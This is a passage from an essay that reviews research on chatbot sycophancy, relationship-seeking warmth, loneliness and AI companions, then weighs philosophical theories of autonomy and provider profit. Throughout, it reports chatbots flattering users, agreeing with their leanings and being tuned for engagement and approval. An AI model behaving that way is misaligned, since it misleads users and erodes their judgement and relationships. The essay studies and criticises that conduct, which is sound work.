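If users won't reward extra flattery, it should not rise steadily, and so far it doesn't seem to have done so. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products of September 2026. Every model raised more points for the user's leaning than against it. But the share of points supporting the user's leaning has been flat since 2024, with an estimated decline of about a quarter of a percentage point a year, well within the margin of error. Nearly three quarters of the models were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment.

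However, chatbots have become more companionable. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for "relationship-seeking", which covers joking, expressing emotion, claiming experiences of one's own and showing a personal interest in the user. The average score rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale.

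These findings are compatible, since a chatbot can become friendlier without agreeing more. Both rely on another AI model to score answers to set prompts, a method that may miss habits that develop over a long conversation. A flat average is only moderately reassuring when the average model already tends to tell users what they want to hear.

### Liking and wanting over four weeks

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, but Dana has used her chatbot for a year, and people's reactions can change a great deal in that time. Psychologists who study addiction distinguish *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, from *wanting*, the drive to seek it again. The two normally go together, but a gambler may still strongly want to play long after he has stopped enjoying it.

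Kirk and colleagues looked for the same separation in people who talk to chatbots. They found a direction in the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour. They then added or subtracted different amounts of it while the model ran, producing five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm and personal. This method is more precise than written instructions, and users can't talk the model out of the behaviour.

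They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the versions and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The study also varied the topic, with some people discussing personal and emotional matters and others discussing politics. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later, bringing the total to 3,534.

After the first session, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had come to like the warm ones a little less and the cold ones more. They never found the warm ones more helpful.

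By contrast, signs of wanting were stronger among users of the warm versions. They were sadder when conversations ended, by an average of 6 points out of 100, and this sadness grew over the month. They were also more interested in having AI companionship in future, again by about 6 points. A single conversation had no such effect a month later. Meanwhile, people's sense that the chatbot understood them declined, and did so faster with the warm versions.

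These are small shifts on a hundred-point scale, and the measures of wanting are indirect. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and people can be sorry to lose something without feeling driven to use it. The researchers paid people to turn up each day, so we can't tell from attendance who would have come back unprompted. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. People who had used it for a month were about twice as likely to do so as those who had used it once, but overall, users of the warm versions were no more likely to do so than users of the cold ones.

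The researchers also sorted participants by how their own ratings changed over time.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell or didn't develop |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Ratings drift for many reasons, and chance alone would account for some of the 23% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, so the comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one extra person showed this pattern. When people also discussed emotional subjects, as users of companion apps do, it was one in 11. Most users evidently don't respond this way, but with millions of users even one in 23 is a large number.

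Moderate warmth produced the largest responses. The warmest version put people off, much as extra sycophancy did not help the economists' chatbot. The typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the level of warmth that produced the most attachment.

A provider that tested a warm chatbot on first impressions would overestimate its lasting appeal nearly threefold, and the tests OpenAI relied on in April 2025 were short. Return visits are also a flawed measure of approval, because people can keep wanting to use a chatbot after they have stopped liking it.

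Kirk and colleagues varied only the chatbot's warmth, though, and not how readily it agreed.

### Three weeks of agreement

The longest experiment on sycophancy itself had somewhat different results. Ibrahim and colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 people in total. In the main study, they randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers chose topics on which people might be about to do something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because agreement could do the most damage there.

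The appeal lasted in this trial. Users of the sycophantic chatbot consistently felt better after talking to it than users of the neutral one did, and their sense of being understood grew slightly over the three weeks, whereas in the British trial it had declined. The two trials used different models and different kinds of conversation, so it's hard to say why. But people may tire of a chatbot's jokes and claims of feeling and not of its readiness to agree.

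The costs showed up elsewhere. People who had used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their dealings with other people, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. They also came closer to treating the chatbot as an equal of friends and family when they wanted advice. Researchers often express such differences as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation:

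*d* = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

| Effect of the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the neutral one | *d* |
|---|---|
| Less satisfaction with social contact, over three weeks | 0.20 |
| Smaller preference for friends and family over AI as a source of advice, over three weeks | 0.19 |
| More effort expected to be understood by a friend, partner or relative, after one conversation | 0.18 |
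| Stronger feeling of having talked the problem through enough, after one conversation | 0.26 |
| Feeling that the chatbot offered understanding and care, after one conversation | 0.54 |
| Feeling that it offered validation and recognised one's strengths, after one conversation | 0.73 |

By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.2 means that a randomly chosen person who used the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The benefits people felt in the conversation were roughly two to four times as large as the social harms.

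Another reason for caution about the drop in social satisfaction is that the researchers had planned to measure it only as an exploratory outcome, not as a test of one of their main predictions. People didn't spend any less time with others, and the sycophantic chatbot did no measurable harm to their general mood. The standard by which they judged other people seems to have changed. People in the neutral group felt clearly better understood by the humans in their lives than by the chatbot, but that difference almost vanished in the sycophantic group.

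This kind of downside is hard for a user to take into account. If Dana starts to find her sister more tiring to talk to, she will probably put it down to her sister. She can weigh the comfort of the chatbot's answers because she feels it every evening, but she can't feel how they have affected her patience. Three weeks is also a short time, and the effect could grow, level off or disappear over a year.

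### Loneliness, benefit and harm

Users of AI companions often say that the relationship helps them, and for short periods they are probably right. The research summary *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026) reports experiments in which a short session with a companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person. The company behind the summary sells a wellbeing app, so it has reason to present the evidence favourably, but the summary also warns that heavier use over months is associated with more loneliness.

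The benefit seems harder to find over two weeks. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a trial by the psychologist Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues of nearly 300 students in their first term at university. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, some talked to a chatbot built to be as supportive as possible, and some wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial found that warm chatbots lifted people's mood slightly after a conversation but brought no measurable improvement in their emotional or social health. People who spent the month discussing emotional subjects finished with very slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

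Experiments like these mostly recruit ordinary adults, who may have less to gain from a companion than people who seek one out. The main evidence on those users is *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 1,131 American users of Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their chat histories. Nature Human Behaviour published the study in August 2026 as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*.

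Only 12% of these users named companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". Those who named companionship reported lower wellbeing, with a standardised coefficient of −0.48, where zero would mean no association. The association was stronger among people who used the chatbot intensively or told it more about themselves. However, heavier use of the app in general was associated with *higher* wellbeing, which is a reason not to treat hours of use as a measure of harm.

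When Stanford University (2026) announced the results, it said that opening up to chatbots had made some people feel worse, and quoted one of the researchers, Diyi Yang, as saying that in many cases "people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". The survey can't show that chatbots caused this. Zhang and colleagues also found that people with fewer friends and relatives to turn to were more likely to use chatbots for companionship. Their wellbeing scale included questions on loneliness, social support and belonging, so a lonely person who felt somewhat better after finding a companion could still score below average and count towards the association.

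Studies that follow people over time can show more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice and found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower wellbeing. In another study, which lasted months, loneliness seemed to lead to chatbot use, and chatbot use to more loneliness. But a second analysis of the same data with a different measure didn't find that chatbot use reduced social connection, and the researchers urged caution, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness study finds*.

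The best way to test whether chatbots affect loneliness is to take them away. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely (a coefficient of −0.10) and saw more people in person. The difference remained two weeks after they went back to using AI. Most of them used ChatGPT chiefly for work and other practical tasks, so they weren't giving up a companion or, in most cases, a flatterer. They had started asking other people for help again. If even practical use makes people slightly lonelier, users could renew their subscriptions for years without noticing the effect.

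Averages can also hide opposite effects. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) draws on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI. Similar systems led to good outcomes for some and neutral or bad outcomes for others. The researchers think companions intensify whatever emotional state a user brings to them. Thirty interviews can't establish that, but this explanation would account for why sincere testimonials and alarming surveys both keep appearing.

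### What nobody has asked long-term users

A person shows *reflective endorsement* of a desire if she still approves of it after learning how it arose and what it leads to. This would be much better evidence of consent than a thumbs-up or a renewed subscription, but no study has yet measured it in people who have used a flattering chatbot for months or years. Participants in the long trials didn't know how the researchers had altered their chatbot. The Reddit users who recognised flattery and wanted it anyway had often used ChatGPT for a long time, but they were self-selected, and nobody gave them a franker alternative to try for a while.

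Such a study would be fairly easy to run, and could begin by showing people their own chatbot's partiality. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* uses a suitable test for this, describing each of 1,591 disputes to a model twice, once from each side. The ordinary version of the model told both parties they had done nothing wrong in 25% of cases, and the most sycophantic version did so in 63%. Dana could describe the quarrel over the funeral from her sister's side and read what the chatbot would tell her sister.

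The researchers would then explain what is known about the effects of prolonged agreement, and what the company earns from her subscription. They would let her use a less flattering version for a few weeks, long enough to get used to its colder manner, and ask her to choose between the two. They would ask again some months later, in case her mood had affected her first answer. A comparison group would get the same choice without the explanation, to show how much it affected people's choices. Ibrahim and colleagues call for part of this: tests of whether being open about a chatbot's style, or warning users about its effects, would change what they prefer.

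Many people might drop the flattery once they had read the chatbot's defence of the other side. Others might want to keep it, saying that they had always known it was flattery and that they get plenty of criticism elsewhere.

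## Can a preference be one's own if a company helped to shape it?

Suppose Dana takes part in that study, reads everything the researchers give her and decides to keep the flattery. Somebody could still object that the decision isn't really hers, because she has spent a year reading praise from a chatbot that its maker tuned to please, and the company may have given her the taste for it. Economists and philosophers argued about the same objection to cars, detergents and soft drinks long before chatbots existed.

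### Galbraith and Hayek on manufactured wants

Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of his book *The Affluent Society*, attacked the idea that a rich country should keep producing more because people want more. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The usual defence of more production is that it satisfies urgent wants.
2. That defence works only if the wants arise independently of the production that satisfies them.
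3. In a rich society, production increasingly creates the wants it satisfies. This happens passively, when people see what their neighbours have bought, and actively, through advertising and salesmanship.
4. So the urgency of people's wants can't justify more production, and people may be no better off at a higher level of output than at a lower one.

Galbraith imagined a man to whom demons gave a new passion every morning, for silk shirts one day and chamber pots the next. He thought it would be right to find the man what he wanted, however strange. But if the man had raised the demons himself, and trying to satisfy his passions only stirred them up, he might do better to get rid of some of the demons.

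Praise can illustrate the last step of the argument. Suppose a user's satisfaction depends on how many compliments she gets relative to how many she expects. Before she had a chatbot, she got two a day and expected three. A year later she gets twenty and expects twenty-one. She is still one short, so she is no more satisfied, although she has paid for eighteen more compliments a day. Real expectations may not rise that fast. The users in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial became slightly less satisfied with other people, which fits the pattern, but they continued to enjoy the chatbot.

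Galbraith added that a want can't be very urgent if an advertiser can create it, because hungry people don't have to be told that they need food. That point helps the companies that sell AI companions, since lonely people also want company without being told.

Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, accepted that people learn most of their wants from others but denied that this makes them unimportant. He wrote that people are probably born wanting only food, shelter and sex, and learn the rest by seeing what others enjoy. Nobody felt a need for novels before anyone had written one, so literature creates the want it satisfies, just as a new detergent does. Schools even employ writers to teach the taste for it. If only innate wants mattered, Hayek's love of Jane Austen would be worthless, along with "the whole cultural achievement of man".

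That example shows that the second premise is false in general, but a narrower version could still be true. Hayek complained that Galbraith's wording blurred the difference between influencing wants and determining them. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. He thought no producer could, because each one's influence competes with that of every other producer and with the example of other consumers.

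This reassurance applies less well to a chatbot than to a detergent. Other people's example does little to correct Dana, because nobody sees her chats the way her neighbours see her car. Rini (2023), in *A Talking Cure for Autonomy Traps*, expects chatbots to take up a growing share of people's conversations and to shape the people who talk to them. As that share grows, the other influences that Hayek relied on shrink. Still, companies are a long way from determining what users want. The warmest chatbot in Kirk and colleagues' trial put people off, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants showed no desire for extra flattery. A provider is one influence among several, though it has more influence on somebody who talks to few other people.

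### Does persuasive advertising violate autonomy?

Galbraith and Hayek argued about whether an economy should satisfy learned wants. In the 1980s, two philosophers took up a separate question, whether a want is the person's own, since even an important want might not be.

Arrington (1982), in *Advertising and behavior control*, concluded that advertising neither inherently nor frequently violates consumers' autonomy. Like Hayek, he held that a desire need not be innate to be a person's own. He proposed that it is hers if she identifies with it and accepts it. In an example from College of Charleston lecture notes on Arrington's paper, a woman learns from an advertisement that she would like a face cream, really wants it and doesn't reject the desire. By Arrington's account, her desire is autonomous even though marketing induced it.

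Arrington argued that he accepted most desires of this kind, since he often bought the same product again "without regret or remorse". A chatbot company could cite its renewals in the same way, but renewal figures don't show whether customers regret renewing.

Crisp (1987), in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire*, thought this far too easy. He argued that many people strongly want not to be manipulated without their knowledge and for no good reason, and that a desire secretly planted by an advertiser conflicts with this. *Autonomy and Manipulation* (Aylsworth, 2022), which refines Crisp's argument, uses the example of Coca-Cola. If the advertisements work by linking the drink with youthful high spirits in the buyer's unconscious, he can't weigh that link as a reason, because he doesn't know it is there. Crisp concluded that persuasive advertising removes the possibility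 of a real decision.

Arrington and Crisp also disagreed about control. Arrington held that an advertiser controls a buyer only if it ensures that every condition necessary for the purchase is met, and a soft-drink advertisement doesn't ensure that anyone is thirsty. Crisp replied with a thought experiment in which an evil genius makes a man dance a jig by using mind control and a desire the man already has. Arrington's definition is too narrow because the genius controls the dancer without having created every condition for the dance.

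Crisp's argument has less force against flattery that someone has asked for, as Dana did when she typed her instruction. He accepted that people are sometimes happy to let others manipulate them, as when they go to see a skilful actor. The argument is much stronger against default flattery. Many participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments thought the flattering chatbot was objective, so they could not take its partiality into account, just as the drinker cannot take into account an association he is unaware of.

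### Three users

Three more invented people will help to compare the tests that philosophers have proposed since.

Walter, a widower in a village that has lost its bus service, talks to a companion app every evening. When he installed it, he would have preferred to see his old friends, but he now says people are tiring and he is better off with the app.

Gareth sings tenor in an amateur opera company and has loved applause since he was six. He tells his chatbot to gush over descriptions of his performances and is cheerfully unashamed of it.

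Nadia, a landscape architect, began using a chatbot to check planning applications. At first its compliments embarrassed her. A year later, she doesn't feel a design is finished until the chatbot has praised it, and a colleague's "fine, send it" disappoints her.

People like Walter and Nadia are easy to find. *The Ethics of Artificial Intimacy* (Blog of the APA, 2025) describes devoted users of Replika and Character.AI who started experimenting for fun and were slowly captivated. Others grew closer to their companions during a divorce, an illness or a period of isolation.

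### Endorsement

Arrington and Crisp borrowed their idea of an autonomous desire from Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires about which first-order desires to have or act on. An unwilling addict craves the drug but wants the craving not to move him, so when he takes it he acts on a desire that isn't really his. A willing addict has the same craving and is content to act on it. Frankfurt thought the willing addict had made the desire his own, even though he couldn't have resisted it.

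All three users pass this test. Walter is content to want his evenings with the app, Gareth enjoys his own vanity, and Nadia says that praise keeps her going. Under this test, it doesn't matter how they came to want these things or what else they could have had. The user with health anxiety in Noshin and colleagues' study would probably fail, since he asked for illness statistics even though he knew what they did to him and deplored it. So would anyone who no longer enjoys the chatbot but still wants it and wishes they didn't.

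One well-known difficulty is a regress. If a second-order desire makes a first-order desire Nadia's own, something has to make the second-order desire hers too, and a third-order desire would raise the same question. Frankfurt's answer was that a person can commit herself to a desire so decisively that no further question arises. Reflection may normally end this way, but a person can be just as decisive about a commitment that someone else instilled in her.

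The planted commitment is the more serious problem for Nadia. The philosopher Richard Lippke argued in 1989 that advertising sells a whole way of life along with the product, so it is no surprise if buyers approve of their desires when they examine them. A chatbot could have the same effect in a more personal way. Leuenberger observes in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* that people form much of their self-image from how others respond to them. Someone whose jokes get laughs may conclude that she is funny. If a chatbot has admired everything Nadia drew for a year, she may have come to think of herself as someone whose work deserves admiration, and she will rely on that self-image when she judges whether her desire for praise is a good one.

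### How the preference arose

John Christman proposed in 1991 that a desire's history matters as well. Aylsworth quotes his three conditions, which come to this:

1. The person didn't resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it.
2. Nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains her lack of resistance.
3. Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

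Gareth easily passes Christman's test. His grandmother clapped when he sang, he liked it, and he would be delighted to hear the story again. But an old desire can also fail. If his father had shown him affection only when he won competitions, and Gareth now resented how that had made him crave applause, he would fail the test even though no company had influenced him.

Nadia's case is much harder to judge, because the answer depends on how somebody describes the process to her. She would hardly resist it if told that she got used to some encouragement at work, but she might well resist it if told that the company trained its model on whatever users rated highly and kept the version that brought people back, and that she stopped trusting her own judgment. Both descriptions could be true, but the fuller one seems right to use here because the first leaves out the part the company controlled.

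Aylsworth expects most people to object once they hear the fuller description of ordinary advertising, since they wouldn't accept someone else's profit as a good reason for manipulating them. This prediction may be too confident. People happily admit that supermarkets put chocolate by the till to make them buy it, and they still buy it. Nadia may not mind either.

It also matters when somebody asks Nadia. She would have objected in her first week, when the compliments still made her wince, but after a year she may not. Under Christman's second condition, her later acceptance counts for little if long exposure to praise has made her worse at questioning it. Nobody has measured whether flattery changes how people examine their own desires.

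Alfred Mele proposed a different historical test in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). He imagined two equally gifted philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works extremely hard because she has long valued hard work, while Beth takes life more easily. Their dean wants more articles, so he hires brainwashers who give Ann's values to Beth overnight. Beth now endorses her hard work as sincerely as Ann does. Frankfurt's test gives the same result for both, yet it seems obvious that Beth's new values aren't her own in the way that Ann's are.

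Mele traced the difference to how Beth got the values. The brainwashers bypassed her ability to examine and control what she cares about, she hadn't arranged for them to do it, and she can't practically get rid of the result. Nadia, by contrast, read each compliment over the year, could have doubted it, and could probably lose the habit in a few months. By Mele's test her preference is probably her own, even if she would object to its history. Christman's test is stricter here because it gives weight to her objection, while Mele's depends on what happened to her capacities.

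Influence that a person has arranged for herself is a special case. Aylsworth imagines Samantha, who has failed to give up smoking and goes to a hypnotist. The hypnotist bypasses her reason by working on an unconscious fear, but she asked for this and still approves of it. If anything, she is more autonomous afterwards. Aylsworth also contrasts two readers of online news. Ricardo tells a site that he wants to read more varied opinions, and it nudges him towards them by playing on his wish to be attractive. Maya has asked for nothing, and her feed stokes her fears until she buys things she doesn't need. Ricardo may accept what the site did to him, while Maya would presumably be furious.

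Dana resembles Ricardo more than she does Maya, because she gave the chatbot its instruction. If its loyalty has influenced her in ways she can't notice, she brought about at least some of that influence herself. But Ricardo got the change he asked for, whereas Dana asked for an ally against her sister. If the chatbot has also made her less willing to hear bad news about a lease, it has gone beyond what she asked for.

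### Adapting to poor options

Walter has passed every test so far, yet he is the user people are most likely to worry about. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) explains the worry. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster called this an adaptive preference. Frustration has made the fox value the grapes less, through a process he isn't aware of, though he has learned nothing new about them. By contrast, Elster had no objection to deliberate self-management, in which someone knowingly trains himself to care less about what he can't have.

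Two stories about Walter differ in how he ranks an evening with friends (*F*), an evening with the app (*A*) and an evening alone (*N*).

| | Friends out of reach | Friends within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Walter makes the best of things | *F* > *A* > *N* | *F* > *A* > *N* |
| Walter's grapes have turned sour | *A* > *F* > *N* | *F* > *A* > *N* |

While the village has no bus, he opens the app every night in both stories, so the company's records are identical. If he is making the best of things, he has an ordinary preference and is choosing sensibly between poor options. His preference is adaptive only if he has stopped wanting to see his friends *because* he can't. Someone could find out by restoring the bus and watching what he does over the following months. If he still chose the app after getting used to his friends again, that would show he really does prefer it.

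Zhang and colleagues found a link between having few friends and using chatbots for companionship. The link is consistent with both explanations, and it can't show whether the same people have stopped wanting human company.

Gareth passes Elster's test because he can get applause from an actual audience. The test also misses the change in Nadia's taste, because she had frank colleagues all along. Her case could become like Walter's, though. If she stops showing drawings to her colleagues and they stop offering opinions, she may eventually say that she never valued their opinions much.

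Later philosophers have criticised the idea that adaptive preferences aren't autonomous. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader argued that many women in poor communities who appear to accept their own deprivation are making shrewd bargains under bad conditions, and that outsiders who diagnose a failure of autonomy are misreading them. Her own definition leaves out autonomy and covers preferences that are inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that she formed in conditions that don't support flourishing, and that she probably wouldn't have formed in better ones. Elizabeth Barnes had already argued in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) that the concept makes it too easy to dismiss disabled people who say they value their lives as they are.

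Khader's definition gives a more sensible account of Walter. An hour with the app each evening is compatible with a decent life, so it wouldn't count as an inappropriate adaptation, even if he would have spent the hour at the pub had there been a bus. Giving up on people altogether might count. In that case, her approach would be to talk to Walter about what he wants and improve his options, rather than declare that the choice isn't his. But her definition depends on a view of what people need to flourish, which Walter may dispute. Elster avoided this problem by looking only at how the preference formed.

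### Why the verdicts differ

| | Walter | Gareth | Nadia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: does the user endorse the desire? | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Christman: would the user have resisted its development? | Passes, unless he is deceiving himself | Passes | Doubtful |
| Mele: did something bypass the user's control? | Passes | Passes | Probably passes |
| Elster: did a lack of options produce it? | Fails if he has soured on people | Passes | Passes |

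Frankfurt's test is the easiest to apply, and the easiest for a company to satisfy, because it concerns how a person regards her desire now. A provider that could make users approve of their own taste for flattery would always pass. Christman and Mele look at how the desire arose, so they can object to a process even if it leaves the person content. Elster looks at what other options the person had. A company can fail Nadia without limiting her options, and Walter's preference can still be a product of his loneliness even if the company treats him impeccably.

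The difference affects who should do what. If Nadia would object to how her taste developed, her complaint is against the company, which could have designed the process differently. Walter's case gives the council a reason to restore his bus. The company didn't take the bus away, so his case gives it at most a reason not to take advantage of his situation. His case also shows that failing Elster's test can't be enough to invalidate consent, because then the people with the fewest friends would lose the right to choose an artificial friend.

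### False beliefs about the chatbot

A person may have an unobjectionable desire and act on it under a mistake. Beatrice Marchegiani's article of 2025 argues that this happens often with chatbots. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* sets out her argument in three lines:

1. Conversations with chatbots are likely to make users falsely believe that chatbots have some human-like attributes.
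2. Such beliefs undermine users' autonomy.
3. So conversations with chatbots are likely to undermine users' autonomy.

The second premise rests on the idea that users who hold these beliefs treat the chatbot as they would a person, and so act in ways that don't carry out their real intentions. But many false beliefs don't damage autonomy. *Undisclosed Conversational AIs* (Marchegiani, 2024), an earlier essay about bots that users mistake for humans, offers two tests for identifying those that do. Under the *intention test*, a false belief matters if the person needed a true one for her choice to match her intention. Someone who boards a train to Cambridge believing that it goes to Oxford fails to do what she meant to do, but if she wrongly believes that her Oxford train goes on to Manchester, she still gets to Oxford. Under the *materiality test*, a false belief matters if a reasonable person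 in her position would take the truth into account. The essay mentions a sales experiment in which purchases fell by 80% when customers knew that they were talking to a bot, so they evidently considered that fact material.

Both tests can be applied to what users believe about a chatbot, even when they know it isn't human. Suppose Walter stays in on Christmas Day so that his chatbot companion won't be lonely. Nobody is there to feel lonely, so his false belief breaks the link between what he intends and what he does. If Nadia shows the chatbot a drawing to find out whether it is good, and the chatbot would have praised a bad one, she also fails to do what she intended. Gareth, by contrast, wants to hear "bravo" and hears it, and his pleasure doesn't depend on a false belief.

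Nadia can be certain that the chatbot is a machine without feelings and still make the mistake of trusting its opinion of her planting scheme. The same review describes a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming in which people who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence were more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with more feeling were slightly less likely to. The study found only correlations, but it suggests that false beliefs about a chatbot's judgement may do more to mislead people who want advice than the belief that it cares about them.

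Marchegiani's first premise is open to dispute, because users who talk as if their companion had feelings may not believe that it does. Friend and Goffin's *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* discusses the proposal that such users are playing make-believe, as readers of a novel do. If Walter is pretending when he says his companion missed him, like a child who says a doll is hungry, he has made no mistake. Staying in on Christmas Day seems different, because he is then acting on the story.

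Many users probably fall somewhere between belief and pretence. The philosopher Robert Noggle calls this a quasi-belief. It influences what a person wants and does as a belief would, but she wouldn't assert it if asked, and it may contradict what she does assert. Walter could sincerely say that the app is only software and still feel guilty about leaving it alone. Kaczmarek, in *Is there anything wrong with allowing oneself to feel liked by a chatbot?*, treats some emotional relationships with AI as self-deception. If that describes Walter, he also fails Christman's third condition, and labelling the app as AI won't help, because he already knows that it is.

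So the argument supports a narrower conclusion than Marchegiani's. A chatbot undermines a user's autonomy in decisions where she relies on something false about the chatbot, whether she believes it or only acts as if she did. A false belief can undermine one decision without affecting the others she makes that evening.

### Are the tests too strict?

Hardly anyone chooses their tastes. A man supports a football club because his father did, and a woman likes coffee because everyone in her first office drank it. If outside influence meant that a preference wasn't one's own, people would have almost no preferences of their own, and it would be unfair to apply that standard only to chatbot users.

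Strict theories of autonomy do risk counting too much influence as a threat to it. In 2001 the philosopher Andrew Sneddon argued that advertising damages people's ability to question their idea of a good life. Anne Cunningham replied in 2003 that by this standard almost any ideology would undermine autonomy, including Catholicism, since believers have little reason to keep looking beyond it. Aylsworth thinks this is partly unfair to Sneddon, who asked only that people be *able* to question their commitments, and who can treat autonomy as a matter of degree. A ban on all influence that bypasses reason would also rule out influence that people may welcome, such as graphic warnings on cigarette packets for smokers who want to quit. Tobacco companies used that kind of argument against the warnings, and judges objected that the pictures were "crafted to evoke a strong emotional response".

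Christman's test is less demanding than it sounds. It requires only minimally rational reflection, which most adults can manage, and it disqualifies a desire only if the person would have resisted its development. The football fan knows where his loyalty came from and likes the story. Hayek could have explained exactly how his teachers got him to like novels and still liked them just as much. Likewise, a good teacher can explain her methods to the class and still succeed.

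That suggests we can treat Nadia fairly by telling her how her taste developed and seeing whether she still endorses it. This approach, called reflective endorsement, combines the better parts of the tests. It respects what she thinks now, as Frankfurt's does, but she has to judge her taste knowing its history, which is Christman's concern. To meet Lippke's worry, she should also have some time away from the praise before she answers. Most people would still endorse their ordinary tastes under these conditions, so the standard isn't too demanding.

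It has a limit in Walter's case. He could learn everything about how he came to prefer the app, approve of it all, and still have no bus. The useful evidence would come from seeing what he chose if his options changed. Until then, it is reasonable to accept that he prefers the app to an empty house without concluding that he prefers it to people.

Dana has something in common with each of them. She has enjoyed being right since childhood, she has had fewer people to talk to since the quarrel, and her patience with criticism may have changed over the year. Her one instruction may therefore reflect several preferences. Her wish for a kind word after a bad day could easily be her own, but her wish never to hear a doubt about the second kitchen might fade within a month of using a franker chatbot.

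## Does the provider's profit weaken the user's consent?

Even if Dana's wish for a kind word is entirely her own, the company that supplies it earns money for as long as she keeps coming back. Profit alone can't invalidate her consent, though many people find it suspicious. If it could, people could validly consent only to what others gave them for free. A baker profits from every loaf Dana buys, but she still buys the bread willingly. A therapist who charges by the hour would earn most from clients who never got better, yet people validly consent to therapy.

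### The argument from profit

A more careful argument looks at what a company does with approval when it profits from it:

1. The provider gains when people keep using its product.
2. It controls the product, and it also decides which behaviour to count as approval.
3. So it will tend to keep whatever wins approval, whether or not users would endorse it on reflection.
4. So the approval it records is weak evidence that users endorse what they are getting.

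The conclusion concerns credible consent. Dana's own consent may still be valid, but her renewal gives other people little reason to think so.

Suppose a product has 100 users, and 50 of them would endorse it if they understood how it worked and what it did to them. The company can't tell which 50. It sees only who approves of the product, and it adjusts the product until more users approve.

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
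|---|---|---|
| Approvals from the 50 who would endorse the product | 45 | 45 |
| Approvals from the 50 who would not | 15 | 40 |
| Total approvals | 60 | 85 |
| Share of approvals that come from endorsers | 75% | 53% |

A user picked at random has a 50% chance of being an endorser. Before the tuning, learning that she approves raises that chance to 75%, because endorsers are three times as likely as other users to approve. After the tuning, it raises the chance only to 53%, so her approval is almost no evidence that she is an endorser. The company can report that approvals have risen by 42%, but all 25 new approvals come from users who would reject the product on reflection.

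The example assumes that tuning wins over only people who wouldn't endorse the product, but tuning can also make a product better. Suppose it raised the number of endorsers to 80, and 72 of them approved, along with 13 of the other 20. The company would again count 85 approvals, but about 85% of them would come from endorsers. Its records would look the same in both cases, which was also the problem with OpenAI's A/B test.

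### Do providers really select for approval?

Providers gain from continued use, if only through renewals. They have considerable but incomplete control over the signals. In April 2025, OpenAI decided to count clicks and return visits and to give its testers' unease less weight, but it couldn't stop people from posting the chatbot's ridiculous answers online. Drug companies also profit from their products and run many of the trials on them, but a regulator expects them to say in advance which outcome they will measure, and then judges the results for itself. A chatbot company can pick its measure of approval after seeing the data, and can keep the results private.

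The claim that providers will keep whatever wins approval is easier to dispute. Knox and colleagues give it some support, pointing out that the developers of XiaoIce, a Chinese companion chatbot, explicitly optimised it for engagement. They also warn against serving only a user's first-order desires, as when someone hands a cigarette to a smoker who is trying to quit. But OpenAI also rewarded its models for correct answers, and its written rules discouraged sycophancy. The argument describes a tendency that companies can resist.

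A defender of the companies would add that the market helps them resist the temptation to flatter. If Dana would, on reflection, prefer frankness, a rival can make money by selling it to her, and a company known for flattery will lose its reputation. The evidence partly supports this. OpenAI withdrew its April update within days of the mockery, and Conlon and Schwardmann found that models on average had not become more sycophantic since 2024.

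But competition works best on qualities that customers can judge. Economists call something a *credence good* if the buyer can't tell how good it was even after using it. Car repairs are the usual example, since most drivers don't know whether the old part needed replacing. Advice about a quarrel is also a credence good. If the chatbot persuades Dana that she doesn't owe her sister an apology, she will never learn how her sister would have responded to one.

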